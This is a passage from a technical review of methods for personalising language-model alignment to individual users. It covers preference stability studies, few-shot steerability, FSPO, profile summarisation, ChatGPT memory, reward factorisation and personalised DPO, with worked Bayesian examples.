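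Demographics helped the model predict how raters it had already seen would judge new texts, but each rater's identifying number helped far more. For raters it had never seen, demographics made almost no difference. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the gain for familiar raters mainly to those with unique combinations of characteristics. If only one rater is a woman in her seventies with a doctorate, that description identifies her, and the model learns her habits rather than anything about women in their seventies.

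A few of a person's own judgements usually predict their other judgements better than demographics do. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B to predict the ratings of unfamiliar people from different kinds of information. On their four large datasets, the person's own earlier ratings helped most. Next was a short description of the person's values, written by another model from those ratings, which kept over 70% of the useful information. Demographics usually added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive, much as in the voting data.

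Groups differ in their average preferences. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Even so, group membership can be a weak predictor of what an individual prefers. For example, if 60% of older users and 40% of younger ones preferred long answers, and the groups were the same size, the gap would be wide enough to reorder a leaderboard. But age would explain only 4% of the variation in preference, and choosing answer length by age would be wrong for two in five users.

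Better groupings may exist. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into eight groups by their values. A person's group predicted their ratings about as well as a personal profile did in the opinion survey and in a dataset on toxic conversations. On hate speech and moral judgements, the groups fell much further short of the personal profiles, so the number of groups needed seems to depend on the question.

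### Stability over days and years

In 2023, PRISM's participants each wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. About 22 months later, Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 returning participants what they had written. 488 of them (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences, although the share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% of participants to 50%.

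Still, 47% of them edited the statement when invited to, by an average of 121 characters. People also easily agree with their own words, particularly when they have asked for honesty and accuracy. The 92% is good evidence that endorsed preferences last, at least general ones, but much weaker evidence that people would make the same choices again.

The evidence that people's choices are stable is weaker. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned after three days to judge 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate was 74% for responses they had first rated much better and 59% for those they had rated slightly better. The sample is tiny, and the result is consistent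 with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 79%. But the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so the changed choices can't be explained by near-identical responses.

If these people are equally uncertain about every pair, repeating 68% of their choices means they pick their favourite 80% of the time, so no model could predict their choices more than 80% of the time. If they are sure about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit is 68%. Either way, the 90% ceiling seems too high for everyday requests. The TL;DR annotators must have been more consistent, since the majority label alone matches their choices 81-87% of the time.

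People can be inconsistent within minutes, too. In PRISM-X, participants rated the four models and also ranked them, and the same model came top on both measures 69% of the time. (Chance would be 25%, so this is better than it looks beside the three-day figure.)

People's general statements about what they value can stay the same for years while their choices vary, because the two describe different things. PRISM's participants also scored how much seven qualities mattered to them, and helpfulness and factual accuracy each averaged about 90 out of 100. Chen and colleagues found that concrete requests predicted how much weight a person gave to length when rating responses, but these scores did not. People who had asked for shorter answers rewarded length less, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. An assistant would learn more about Ines from one complaint that a reply was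 too long than from her saying that she values helpfulness.

### Whether preferences are too unstable to learn

A sceptic can go further and argue that people often have no settled preference to find. Psychologists have argued for decades that people construct many of their preferences when asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this research to AI training. It cites a 1971 study by Lichtenstein and Slovic in which people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adds that annotators failed to notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences. On this view, a model fitted to Marta's answers on Monday may not reflect what she would prefer on another day.

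The objection is more serious for personalised training than for pooled training, where random errors average out across thousands of annotators. A user adapter has only one person's choices to average over.

But unreliable choices can still carry information. If Ines picks the shorter response 80% of the time, the majority of five choices will match her preference 94% of the time. If she picks it only 60% of the time, the majority of 25 choices will match it 85% of the time, and about 100 choices are needed to reach 98%. Real comparisons are harder to learn from, because two responses usually differ in tone and content as well as length. That is one reason why Chen and colleagues learned so little about each person from six conversations, even though the differences between people were stable.

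Some of the apparent noise in one person's preferences may also come from changes in circumstances that the model has no information about. Marta, for example, might want short drafts on busy days and fuller ones when a decision is contentious.

The sceptic has a stronger case about slight preferences, which people in the three-day study reversed or dropped about four times in ten. Training on those would achieve little. Strong, concrete preferences are better candidates, and users should be able to correct whatever the system has recorded, just as nearly half of the PRISM-X participants corrected their own words.

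## Adapting from a few examples in the prompt

The easiest way to use a person's past choices is to put them in the prompt, which is called few-shot adaptation. A handful of examples can be enough because the model has already learned from many writers' text what different kinds of people tend to want, so the examples only have to indicate which kind of person is asking.

### Inferring the kind of user

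Suppose 20% of an assistant's users are like Ines and choose a terse reply over a detailed one 90% of the time. The other 80% choose the terse reply only 20% of the time. A new user arrives and picks the terse reply. Bayes' rule gives the odds that she belongs to the terse group:

new odds = old odds × P(her choice | terse group) / P(her choice | everyone else)

The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. A terse choice multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which gives 1.125, or a probability of 53%. A second terse choice raises the probability to 84% and a third to 96%. A detailed choice multiplies the odds by 0.1 / 0.8, so if her fourth choice were detailed, the probability would fall to 74%.

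What the assistant needs to predict is her next choice:

P(terse next) = 0.9 × P(terse group) + 0.2 × P(everyone else)

This starts at 34% and reaches 87% after three terse choices. It can never pass 90%, because even people in the terse group sometimes want detail.

Pooled training can shrink a large minority to almost nothing in the model's predictions. If the model starts out giving the terse group 1% instead of 20%, the same evidence has much less effect:

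| Terse choices so far | Terse group, starting at 20% | Terse next | Terse group, starting at 1% | Terse next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 34% | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 53% | 57% | 4% | 23% |
| 2 | 84% | 78% | 17% | 32% |
| 3 | 96% | 87% | 48% | 54% |

The overconfident model needs five terse choices to reach 95%. If it started at one in a million, it would need ten to pass 50%. Few users will supply ten examples of the same preference.

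The calculation treats the choices as independent. If Ines made all three in one rushed afternoon, and only because she was rushed, they amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and 53% is a better estimate than 96%. The calculation also assumes that users come in two types, which real users don't. Training on text rewards a language model for doing something close to this calculation, though nobody programs it in, because a document that opens tersely usually stays terse.

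### Why post-training makes models harder to steer

Examples in a prompt can show a model which task to perform or give it new information. Three English sentences with their French translations show the model that it should translate, which it already knows how to do. Three of Marta's emails, followed by a request for a fourth in her style, supply facts about Marta that the model could not have had. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls the first use capability elicitation. It calls the ability behind the second in-context steerability, meaning how well a model changes its predictions in response to new evidence in the prompt, and notes that this resembles Bayesian reasoning.

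Researchers measured steerability with more than 90 tasks drawn from over 40 sources. Many of the tasks consist of one person's survey answers, ratings or choices between chatbot responses. The model receives a description of the task and some earlier answers, and has to predict the next one. The researchers compared the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, all open models from 2024 and 2025, with the instruction-tuned versions their developers released as assistants.

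Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. In nearly all the others it made no significant difference. On eight tests of general ability, where each question has a right answer, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could therefore still learn from examples what task to do, but they were worse than untuned models at learning what a particular person was like.

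The exception is predicting which chatbot response an individual would prefer, the task closest to personalised alignment, which accounted for two of the seven improvements. Gemma's accuracy on this task rose from 38% to 45%, though Qwen's fell from 52% to 46%. Sorensen and colleagues point out that developers optimise assistants for chat preferences, so some of the gain may come from general knowledge of what people like.

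Accuracy also understates the damage, because a model can keep the same best guess while becoming far too sure of it. One task was to predict a person's World Values Survey answers from their earlier ones. Instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42% to 40%, but raised its average loss (−log of the probability it gave to the person's real answer) from 1.50 to 4.10. The typical probability of the real answer thus fell from e^(−1.50), or 22%, to e^(−4.10), or under 2%. This is the same problem as starting at 1% in the terse example.

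The proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains the base model on sequences that each come from a single source, such as one person. Each sequence contains a description followed by many of that source's answers in random order, along with any questions. The training adjusts the model only on its predictions of the answers. The model has only the description when it predicts the first answer, so it does best by giving each possible answer the right probability. For later answers, it does best by updating on the earlier ones exactly as far as they warrant. With the users in the terse example, this training would reward predicting a 34% chance that the first choice is terse and an 87% chance after three terse choices. The researchers left the description out of a fifth of the sequences, so that the model had to rely on the examples alone.

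On data sources that the models had not trained on, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in three, worsened in two and stayed level in ten. On free text, the two mostly tied. Spectrum Tuning also made the probabilities better calibrated. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points after Spectrum Tuning, against 1.5 for the base model and 22 for the instruction-tuned one.

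So the method mostly preserves an ability that base models already have. It can also restore most of that ability in the instruction-tuned models. When the team applied the same training to these models, their average loss on the multiple-choice tasks fell from 2.62 to 1.08 times that of the standard Spectrum-Tuned models.

However, the resulting models are poorer assistants. They scored about as well as base models on general ability, below the instruction-tuned versions, and often ignored explicit limits such as "In five words". Ines would get a model that is better at predicting that she wants two lines, but that follows her instructions less reliably when she asks for them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the two goals may conflict so deeply that developers will need a separate model for each, or some way of combining them when answering.

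### Training an assistant to use a person's choices

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, keep the assistant and train it to make use of a user's earlier choices. FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimisation. It needs comparisons labelled with an anonymous number for whoever made them. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a user and put several of that user's past choices in the prompt, each with the question, both responses and a note of which one the user chose.
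2. Add another question that the same user has judged, without revealing the choice.
3. Adjust the model to favour the response the user chose, using DPO or a close relative called IPO. (DPO always rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses, while IPO aims for a gap of fixed size.)
4. Move on to a different user, who may have chosen the opposite.

When two users make opposite choices, the model can satisfy both here by making its answer depend on each user's examples. In pooled training, those choices would pull the model in opposite directions. After training, a new user's choices go into the prompt and the weights don't change. An optional step trains the model to write a short description of the user from the examples before it answers.

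Few datasets contain enough choices per person for this, so the team invented users. For Roleplay, the broadest of their three tests, they created 1,500 personas from combinations of age, region and gender, and had GPT-4o judge which of two responses each persona would prefer. Often the persona didn't indicate a preference. For example, one was a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals, which doesn't imply whether she would rather start a marketing career by freelancing or by building her own website. In such cases the procedure picked a response at random and added a matching detail to the persona, such as her liking for hands-on experience, so that later judgements would agree with that choice.

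The refinement made the personas much more consistent. Repeated judgements for the same persona went from about as uncertain as a 66/34 split to about as uncertain as a 97/3 split. Real people are far less consistent, as the three-day study of repeated choices showed.

The table gives results for Roleplay users and questions that the model had not trained on. Every method starts from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Each figure is how often GPT-4o, after reading the persona, preferred that method's answer to the starting model's.

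| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Pooled preference training (IPO), no past choices | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description first | 90.3% |
| True persona in the prompt, no training | 90.9% |

Pooled training alone accounts for 22 of FSPO's 33 points above an even split. FSPO won 66%, 69% and 72% of comparisons with one, two and four past choices, and pulled ahead of the pooled model only with eight. The win rates in the last two rows are high, probably in part because the judge favoured answers that echoed the description it was given, and those methods used or tried to recover the same kind of description.

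The team then recruited 50 real people, who each made nine choices before comparing answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO to the starting model 68.2% of the time, and to a version fine-tuned on sample answers 72.3%. The headline figure of 70% is about the average of the two. The version of *FSPO* published at the machine learning conference ICLR (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same win rates and the same 87% average across the tests with synthetic users.

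This is good evidence that training on synthetic users can produce answers that real people like. It is weaker evidence for personalisation, because neither opponent had gone through preference training on the FSPO data. The human study left out the obvious opponent, the pooled model, which beat the starting model 72.4% of the time with synthetic users. The 68% win rate could therefore come largely from ordinary preference training. The researchers did prevent some other unfair advantages by matching the answers for length, formatting and number of viewpoints.

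Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO on PRISM, where it picked the preferred response 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO. This 21-point gain is hard to reconcile with the reanalysis by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, in which information about the person hardly helped. The FSPO paper describes the test in a single paragraph, and somebody should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

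A partial replication on Roleplay had much worse results. In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same Llama model using DPO, with users' raw choices in the prompt, an approach they regard as covering FSPO. Their model won only 39% of comparisons with the untrained model, whereas the DPO version of FSPO had won 81%. They used 20,000 training examples, far fewer than FSPO used. Other details must also have differed, because putting the choices in the prompt without training won 35% of comparisons in their experiment and 63% in the original. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the amount of data and on how the prompt presents the choices.

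### Raw examples, retrieved examples and written profiles

A system can put a user's history into the prompt unchanged, select parts of it, or rewrite it as a description, and each option has a different drawback.

Raw examples lose the least information. They preserve how often Ines chose terse replies, what the questions were about, and the exceptions she made. They also preserve all the irrelevant details, which the model has to filter out each time it answers. In the POPI experiments, four to eight past choices took up about 3,000 tokens.

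Retrieval keeps the original wording but includes only the examples that resemble the current request. If Ines wants bluntness about letters and patience about tax, a search for earlier letters will find the right evidence, while a general description might miss the difference. But the examples left out may matter. The first time she asks about a poem, the search may find nothing similar, even though her choosing blunt answers twenty times on other subjects would have been a strong hint. Selecting examples can still be worthwhile despite this loss, as it was with Poole and Jahanbakhsh's value profiles.

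A written profile is shorter than the examples it summarises, and the user can read and correct it. But it usually omits how strong the evidence is. "Prefers concise answers" could describe someone who chose the short reply three times out of three or thirty times out of forty. The second user's preferences are much better established, and that user is also more likely to want a long reply occasionally. A profile is also limited by its author's judgment of what matters. A model that hasn't been trained to summarise users' choices tends to produce several hundred tokens that would fit almost anybody.

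*HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025) tries to improve on this by checking the description against the user's own writing. A language model is given a few texts by one author and proposes up to ten hypotheses about how that person writes. The procedure scores the hypotheses by how accurate they are on the texts and refines them over several rounds. The remaining hypotheses then go into the prompt of any model writing for that author. For one person, who had emailed her lab mates about a social event with "EYE SCREAM" in capitals, the hypotheses included slang, exclamation marks and a humorous tone.

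The tests compared HyPerAlign with DITTO, which fine-tunes a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each author's texts. When HyPerAlign also used Mistral 7B, a judge preferred its output about 67% of the time, both for emails and blog posts and for news articles. With GPT-4, the rate was 97% for emails and blog posts and 55% for news, but those figures also include GPT-4's advantage over a much smaller model. More seriously, the judge used the same list of hypotheses that HyPerAlign had put in its prompt. Gârbacea and Tan acknowledge that this favours their method, and they also ran a version in which the judge saw the author's own texts instead.

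Such a method learns little from impersonal writing. For a business reporter, the hypotheses included a neutral tone, company names and plenty of financial figures, which describe the genre more than the reporter. The model can also copy details that are too specific. The ice cream email included the joke "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone!", and the model reused it in an invitation to Thanksgiving dinner. A description of how someone writes also covers only one kind of preference. It would help an assistant draft Ines's letters, but would not show what sort of comments she wants on them.

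POPI trains the model that writes the profile. For each user, this summariser writes eight candidate summaries. A second model, which stays fixed, reads each summary and a question the user has judged. A summary earns a higher reward the more it helps the second model favour the response the user chose, and reinforcement learning makes summaries like the better ones more common. The average loss that this process reduces has three parts:

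loss = error of the answering model + uncertainty without the summary − information in the summary

Information here means how much the summary improves the best possible prediction of the user's choices, beyond what the question already reveals. In the terse example, someone who knows only the overall 34% rate can achieve an average loss of 0.64 at best. A summary that correctly stated each user's group would reduce this to 0.47, so it carries 0.18 units of information, calculated from the unrounded losses. The remaining loss comes from people's inconsistency, which no summary can remove.

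Chen, Liu and colleagues compared the options on three tasks. In ELIX, the model explains topics at the user's level of education. In Review, it writes reviews in the user's preferred tone and length, and in Roleplay, it answers general questions from varied personas. The table shows how often a judge preferred Llama 3.2 3B with each kind of information to the same model without any, followed by the number of tokens the information added to the prompt. The answering model had no extra training.

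| In the prompt | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw choices | 49% (3,175) | 53% (3,049) | 35% (3,021) |
| Untrained summary | 47% (536) | 58% (535) | 39% (529) |
| Trained summary | 64% (53) | 81% (321) | 55% (200) |

On Roleplay, raw choices made the answers worse than knowing nothing about the user. Chen and colleagues think this is because eight choices on scattered topics contain little relevant to the next question and many distractions. Training shortened the summaries without any instruction to do so, but brevity wasn't what helped. When the team told the untrained summariser to be brief, its ELIX summaries fell to 79 tokens and still won only 48%. The trained summaries were more specific. The one for a user whose hidden persona was a child described a preference for "child-centric language and simple definitions".

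Because the summaries are in plain English, other models can use them, unlike the learned user vectors in the next section. The team gave the ELIX summaries to eight models not used in training, which won 71% of comparisons on average with summaries and 63% with raw choices. The effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest, won 27% with raw choices and 63% with summaries. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, won 79% with raw choices and 71% with summaries, and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well with either. A capable model can apparently work out much of what the user prefers from the raw choices. The leading assistants of late 2026 are stronger than any of these, so for them the main attraction of a summary may be that it takes little compute and the user can check it.

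A single summary assumes that the user wants much the same thing from every answer. The team also tried writing a new summary for each question, which raised the average on ELIX only from 71% to 72%. But ELIX preferences depend on the user's level of education, which stays the same from one question to the next. Ines's wish for patience is a harder case because it is specific to tax.

### Memory in ChatGPT

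ChatGPT combines several of these options. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on custom instructions, saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The user writes the custom instructions, while saved memories are details that either the user or ChatGPT can decide to store. A newer system, improved memory, keeps a broader summary of the user and continually updates it. ChatGPT looks for relevant material in these sources when it is likely to improve a response, and doesn't search the whole history every time.

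OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful facts into later chats, respects preferences and constraints such as being vegetarian, and stays current, so that a party planned for next Saturday is later treated as past. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, and recall of facts from 67.9% to 82.8%. Remembering a preference is evidently easier than acting on it, and ChatGPT still falls short on more than a quarter of the preference test. It can also apply a memory where it doesn't belong, which the section on overfitting covers.

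Users can read the memory summary, correct it, and often see which sources contributed to a response. Removing a saved detail completely takes more effort, because the user has to delete the memory, the chat where she first mentioned it, and any copies in files or connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to the detail but leaves the source in place.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) is the best independent study of what ChatGPT stores. It analysed 2,050 memory entries donated by people who had requested their own data under European privacy law. Of the 80 participants, 65 had entries. 4% of the entries followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "store", so ChatGPT had initiated the other 96%. About 28% of entries contained personal data as the law defines it. Some 35% of participants had health information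 in memory, although OpenAI's stated policy is not to store sensitive details unless the user asks.

The study also classed 52% of entries as psychological, but the category is broad. Nearly three quarters of these entries recorded desires, and 14% recorded emotions. Desires include ordinary preferences and goals, which an assistant needs to know to adapt to someone. A social media post quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) exaggerated this finding, claiming that every user has a secret profile.

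Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure measures how many of the words in a memory also appear in the user's history, which is a lenient test when the history is long. In a more informative check, GPT-4o compared each memory with the history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't see.

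One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the entry "User likes Nirvana." The judge rated this as weakly supported. The guess is sensible, since most people who make that request like the band, but this user might have been choosing a present for someone else. A Bayesian calculation would give the guess a high probability and lower it if later requests suggested otherwise. The saved entry instead records it as a fact, in the same form as something the user had said. The study covers the older list of saved memories, and improved memory may handle such cases better because it revises its summary as new chats come in.

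## Describing a new user by preferences learned from others

A model given a few of a user's choices in its prompt has to infer what else she might like. A developer with labelled feedback from many earlier users can reduce this guesswork by learning in advance which preferences tend to occur together. If people who choose short answers usually dislike small talk too, a new user's choice of a short answer is evidence that she has both preferences. Recommender systems face the same task, known as the cold-start problem, whenever someone new signs up.

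The usual solution assumes that people differ along a small number of shared dimensions. *LoRe* (2025) represents preferences as a table with a row for each user and a column for each response the user might judge, and assumes that every row is a weighted mixture of a few basic rows. A table of 10,000 users and 100,000 responses has a billion entries, but eight basic rows and eight weights per user contain 880,000 numbers in total. A new user adds eight unknown weights, and a handful of answers can narrow them down considerably.

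### Reward factorisation

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, turn this into a method they call PReF. It writes the reward as

r(prompt, response, user) = w(user) · φ(prompt, response)

Here φ is a network that gives every response a few scores, which are the same for all users. The user vector w holds one weight per score, and the dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

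P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(w(user) · (φ(a) − φ(b)))

Training on the earlier users adjusts φ and all their vectors together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Nobody specifies what the scores should measure. This joint fit is unstable, partly because different solutions give identical predictions. For example, doubling every score and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. PReF therefore starts from a standard factorisation of the table of choices and penalises large weights.

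For a new user, φ stays fixed and only w is unknown, which makes the problem an ordinary logistic regression. If d is the chosen response's scores minus the rejected one's, the best w maximises

sum over her choices of log sigmoid(w · d) − (c/2) × |w|²

The penalty, with strength c, keeps the weights near zero until her choices provide enough evidence to move them. A system can then generate several responses and keep the one with the highest reward, without further training the language model.

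Suppose φ has just two scores, brevity and warmth, and c is 1. Ines is new, so both her weights start at zero and every prediction is 50%. She then makes three choices between responses that differ by one point on each quality mentioned.

| Ines chooses | over | Brevity weight | Warmth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| brief and plain | long and warm | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| brief and warm | long and plain | 0.67 | 0 |
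| brief and plain | brief and warm | 0.68 | −0.30 |

Ines's first choice doesn't show whether she likes brevity or dislikes warmth, so the model attributes it equally to both. The second comparison pairs brevity with warmth, and her answer shows that brevity matters more to her. The third shows that she mildly dislikes warmth. The model now predicts a 73% chance that she prefers a brief, plain reply to a long, warm one, and a 59% chance that she prefers a brief, warm reply to a long, plain one.

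### Choosing informative questions

If the second question had merely repeated the first and Ines had given the same answer, her weights would have been 0.52 and −0.52. The model would still have predicted 50% for a brief, warm reply against a long, plain one, and further repeats would not have helped. PReF avoids such questions by choosing the comparison whose prediction is most uncertain given what the user has already answered:

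uncertainty(d) = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = c × I + sum over past comparisons of p(1 − p) d dᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and p is the probability that the current weights give to the user's choice. Each past comparison adds information to H only along its own direction, and it adds the most when p is close to 50%. After Ines's first answer, the uncertainty is 1.41 for the comparison that separates brevity from plainness and 1.18 for a repeat of the first comparison. The system can also generate a suitable pair by steering two responses towards opposite ends of the most uncertain direction. In tests with simulated choices, 15 questions selected this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

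More scores can describe people more finely, but they require estimating more weights for each new user. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six scores when they had 40 answers per simulated user.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to named preferences. The system learns from earlier users' complete profiles which preferences go together, then uses Bayes' rule to choose questions and to predict preferences it never asked about. It reached 80.8% alignment with users' true preferences, compared with 68.5% for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning questioner also needed at least 2.5 times as many interactions.

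### The test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues learned φ for their human test from 84 simulated users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as a liking for long or short answers. The researchers then asked 28 volunteers to choose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The researchers used the first 15 choices to fit each volunteer's weights. For the other 15 prompts, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version of it personalised with those weights. The volunteers did not know about this division. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

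This result is encouraging because scores learned from crude simulations still helped produce answers that real people liked. The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, so the benefit probably varied considerably between volunteers. A more serious limitation is that the test compared tailored answers only with the default, and not with answers tailored to a different volunteer. Some changes of style might please almost everybody, so those answers could also have beaten the default. The test therefore can't show how much of the 67% came from fitting the individual.

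The weights also did better than users' own instructions in a simulated test. PRISM's participants had written system prompts, which are standing instructions to a model. Answers that followed these prompts beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, while PReF's answers beat them 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. But language models playing the participants made those choices and judged the results, and their preferences may have been easier to fit than those of the real participants.

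### Personalised DPO

PReF changes which response a user receives. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, instead train the language model to write differently for each user. They put a user vector in front of the prompt, where it occupies the space of a few tokens but contains learned numbers instead of words. One version builds the vector from K components that all users share:

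e(user) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K

Training optimizes the components v, each user's weights w and the language model together. A simpler version represents each user as a shared vector plus a personal offset.

Each recorded choice contributes two terms to the loss:

loss = −α × log sigmoid(m(user)) − (1 − α) × log sigmoid(m(generic))

Both m(user) and m(generic) are the difference between the two responses' DPO rewards, β × log(new / old). The model computes the new probabilities with the user's vector in its input for m(user), and with a vector that represents no particular person for m(generic).

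As in FSPO, opposite choices by Ines and Tom don't cancel out in the user term. Here, that is because each choice comes with a different vector. The generic term is pooled DPO on the same choices with the names removed. If Ines chose a short answer, and her reward gap is 1 while the generic gap is −1, the user loss is 0.31 and the generic loss is 1.31. With α at 0.5, the total is 0.81. Her choice moves the generic vector slightly towards short answers, but the choices of the majority, who like long ones, move it back. Setting α to 0 would give pooled training, and setting it to 1 would remove the training that makes the generic vector useful on its own.

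The method represents a new user with the generic vector, plus any written description of herself she supplies. Without a description, she gets roughly what a pooled model would give her. The method has no built-in way to infer her preferences from a few answers, though a developer could freeze the components and fit only her weights, as PReF does.

In a controlled test with GPT-J 6B, an open model from 2021, Li and colleagues relabelled the choices of ten annotators of Reddit summaries so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. With the generic vector, the trained model wrote summaries about as long as those from pooled DPO. It wrote nothing when given the vectors of the three annotators who preferred shorter summaries.

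Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as correct, since someone who always prefers the shorter text should like an empty one best. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the model had extrapolated. But Ines wants two lines. Comparisons show which direction a user prefers, but not necessarily how far she wants to go. PReF's reward has the same weakness, because a positive weight on brevity keeps raising the reward as the text gets shorter. PAL avoids this by giving each user an ideal point and rewarding closeness to it. However, when Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated users, PAL scored 61% after 20 answers and PReF scored 85%.

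On P-SOUPS, whose simulated users want opposite things, GPT-4 preferred personalised DPO's answers to those of pooled DPO 91% of the time. It also preferred them 70% of the time to answers from a model that had the user's preference in its prompt. On PRISM, with GPT-4o playing the participants, the win rate over pooled DPO was 62-66%, but on only 76 samples from 20 people. (A trial with real people comes in a later section.)

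### Inferring the vector without more training

Variational preference learning uses a second network, called an encoder, to produce the user vector directly from a few comparisons. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, have the encoder output a range of plausible vectors, described by a mean and a spread. A reward model then scores responses given a vector z drawn from that range. Training minimises

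−log P(user's choices | z) + β × (divergence of the encoder's range from a standard normal distribution)

The divergence term penalises narrow conclusions about a user, so the model draws them only when they improve its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The model needs no further training for a new user, and the spread of its estimate of that user shows which questions to ask. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed. The researchers also simulated one user who judged text by helpfulness and another who judged it by honesty, and kept only the pairs of texts on which they disagreed. A version based on Llama-2-7B predicted 76% of their choices, compared with 47% for a pooled model.

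The method can fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model may learn to predict choices from the responses alone and ignore z, which makes it a pooled model again. They tested for this by reversing every choice a user had made to create an imaginary opposite user. A working encoder should give the two users very different vectors, but the failed one gave them almost the same vector. Their remedy includes training the encoder to give the two users opposite vectors.

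Something similar may have happened in the comparison by Dong and colleagues. On PersonalLLM, variational preference learning had the same accuracy as the pooled model, to two decimal places, for all eight users. Both methods were 35% accurate for the user who usually rejected the majority's choice.

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use a simpler encoder, which averages a user's comparisons into a single vector. They tested it on two artificial types of user who agreed on half of all pairs. A model with no information about the user can therefore get 75% right, by predicting the agreed half correctly and guessing the rest. Their model scored 75% without seeing any of the user's choices, 88% after seeing three and 97% after seeing ten. In a DPO version, the encoder's output adjusts the language model's parameters, so it directly affects what the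 model writes.

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a small separate network on many groups or individuals, without using an explicit user vector. At each training step, the network receives some of one person's ratings, along with a language model's numerical summaries of the rated responses, and predicts that person's other ratings. In one experiment, the network was given 12 of a person's answers to an opinion survey and predicted the other 18 more accurately than the alternatives did across 15 topics. The survey questions were multiple-choice, and answering them is much simpler than judging long responses.

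Dong and colleagues tested this method on longer responses, using new simulated users from PersonalLLM. The table shows how many choices each method predicted correctly, given 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from the new user.

| Method | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar earlier user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model with further training | 71% | 73% | 72% |
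| Group Preference Optimization | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Separate models trained on each user's full data, about 100,000 comparisons, also reached 85%. So 30 comparisons recovered most of the possible gain, and 100 recovered all of it. Using the nearest earlier user's model hardly helped, which suggests that combining information from several users matters.

The same method did no better than chance on P-SOUPS, even with 50,000 training comparisons. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the strong disagreement between its users. Six users with opposite tastes may also be too few to reveal much shared structure. PersonalLLM, by contrast, is almost ideal for a method that learns from earlier users, because Zollo and colleagues built every user, including new ones, by mixing the same reward models.

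### A user whose taste lies outside the span

The span of φ is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can produce. A real new user's reward may fall outside it. Suppose φ still measures only brevity and warmth, and Yusuf cares only about whether a response gives its sources. A sourced response is worth two points more to him than an unsourced one, so he picks it 88% of the time when offered both. No earlier user cared about sources, and φ has no score for them.

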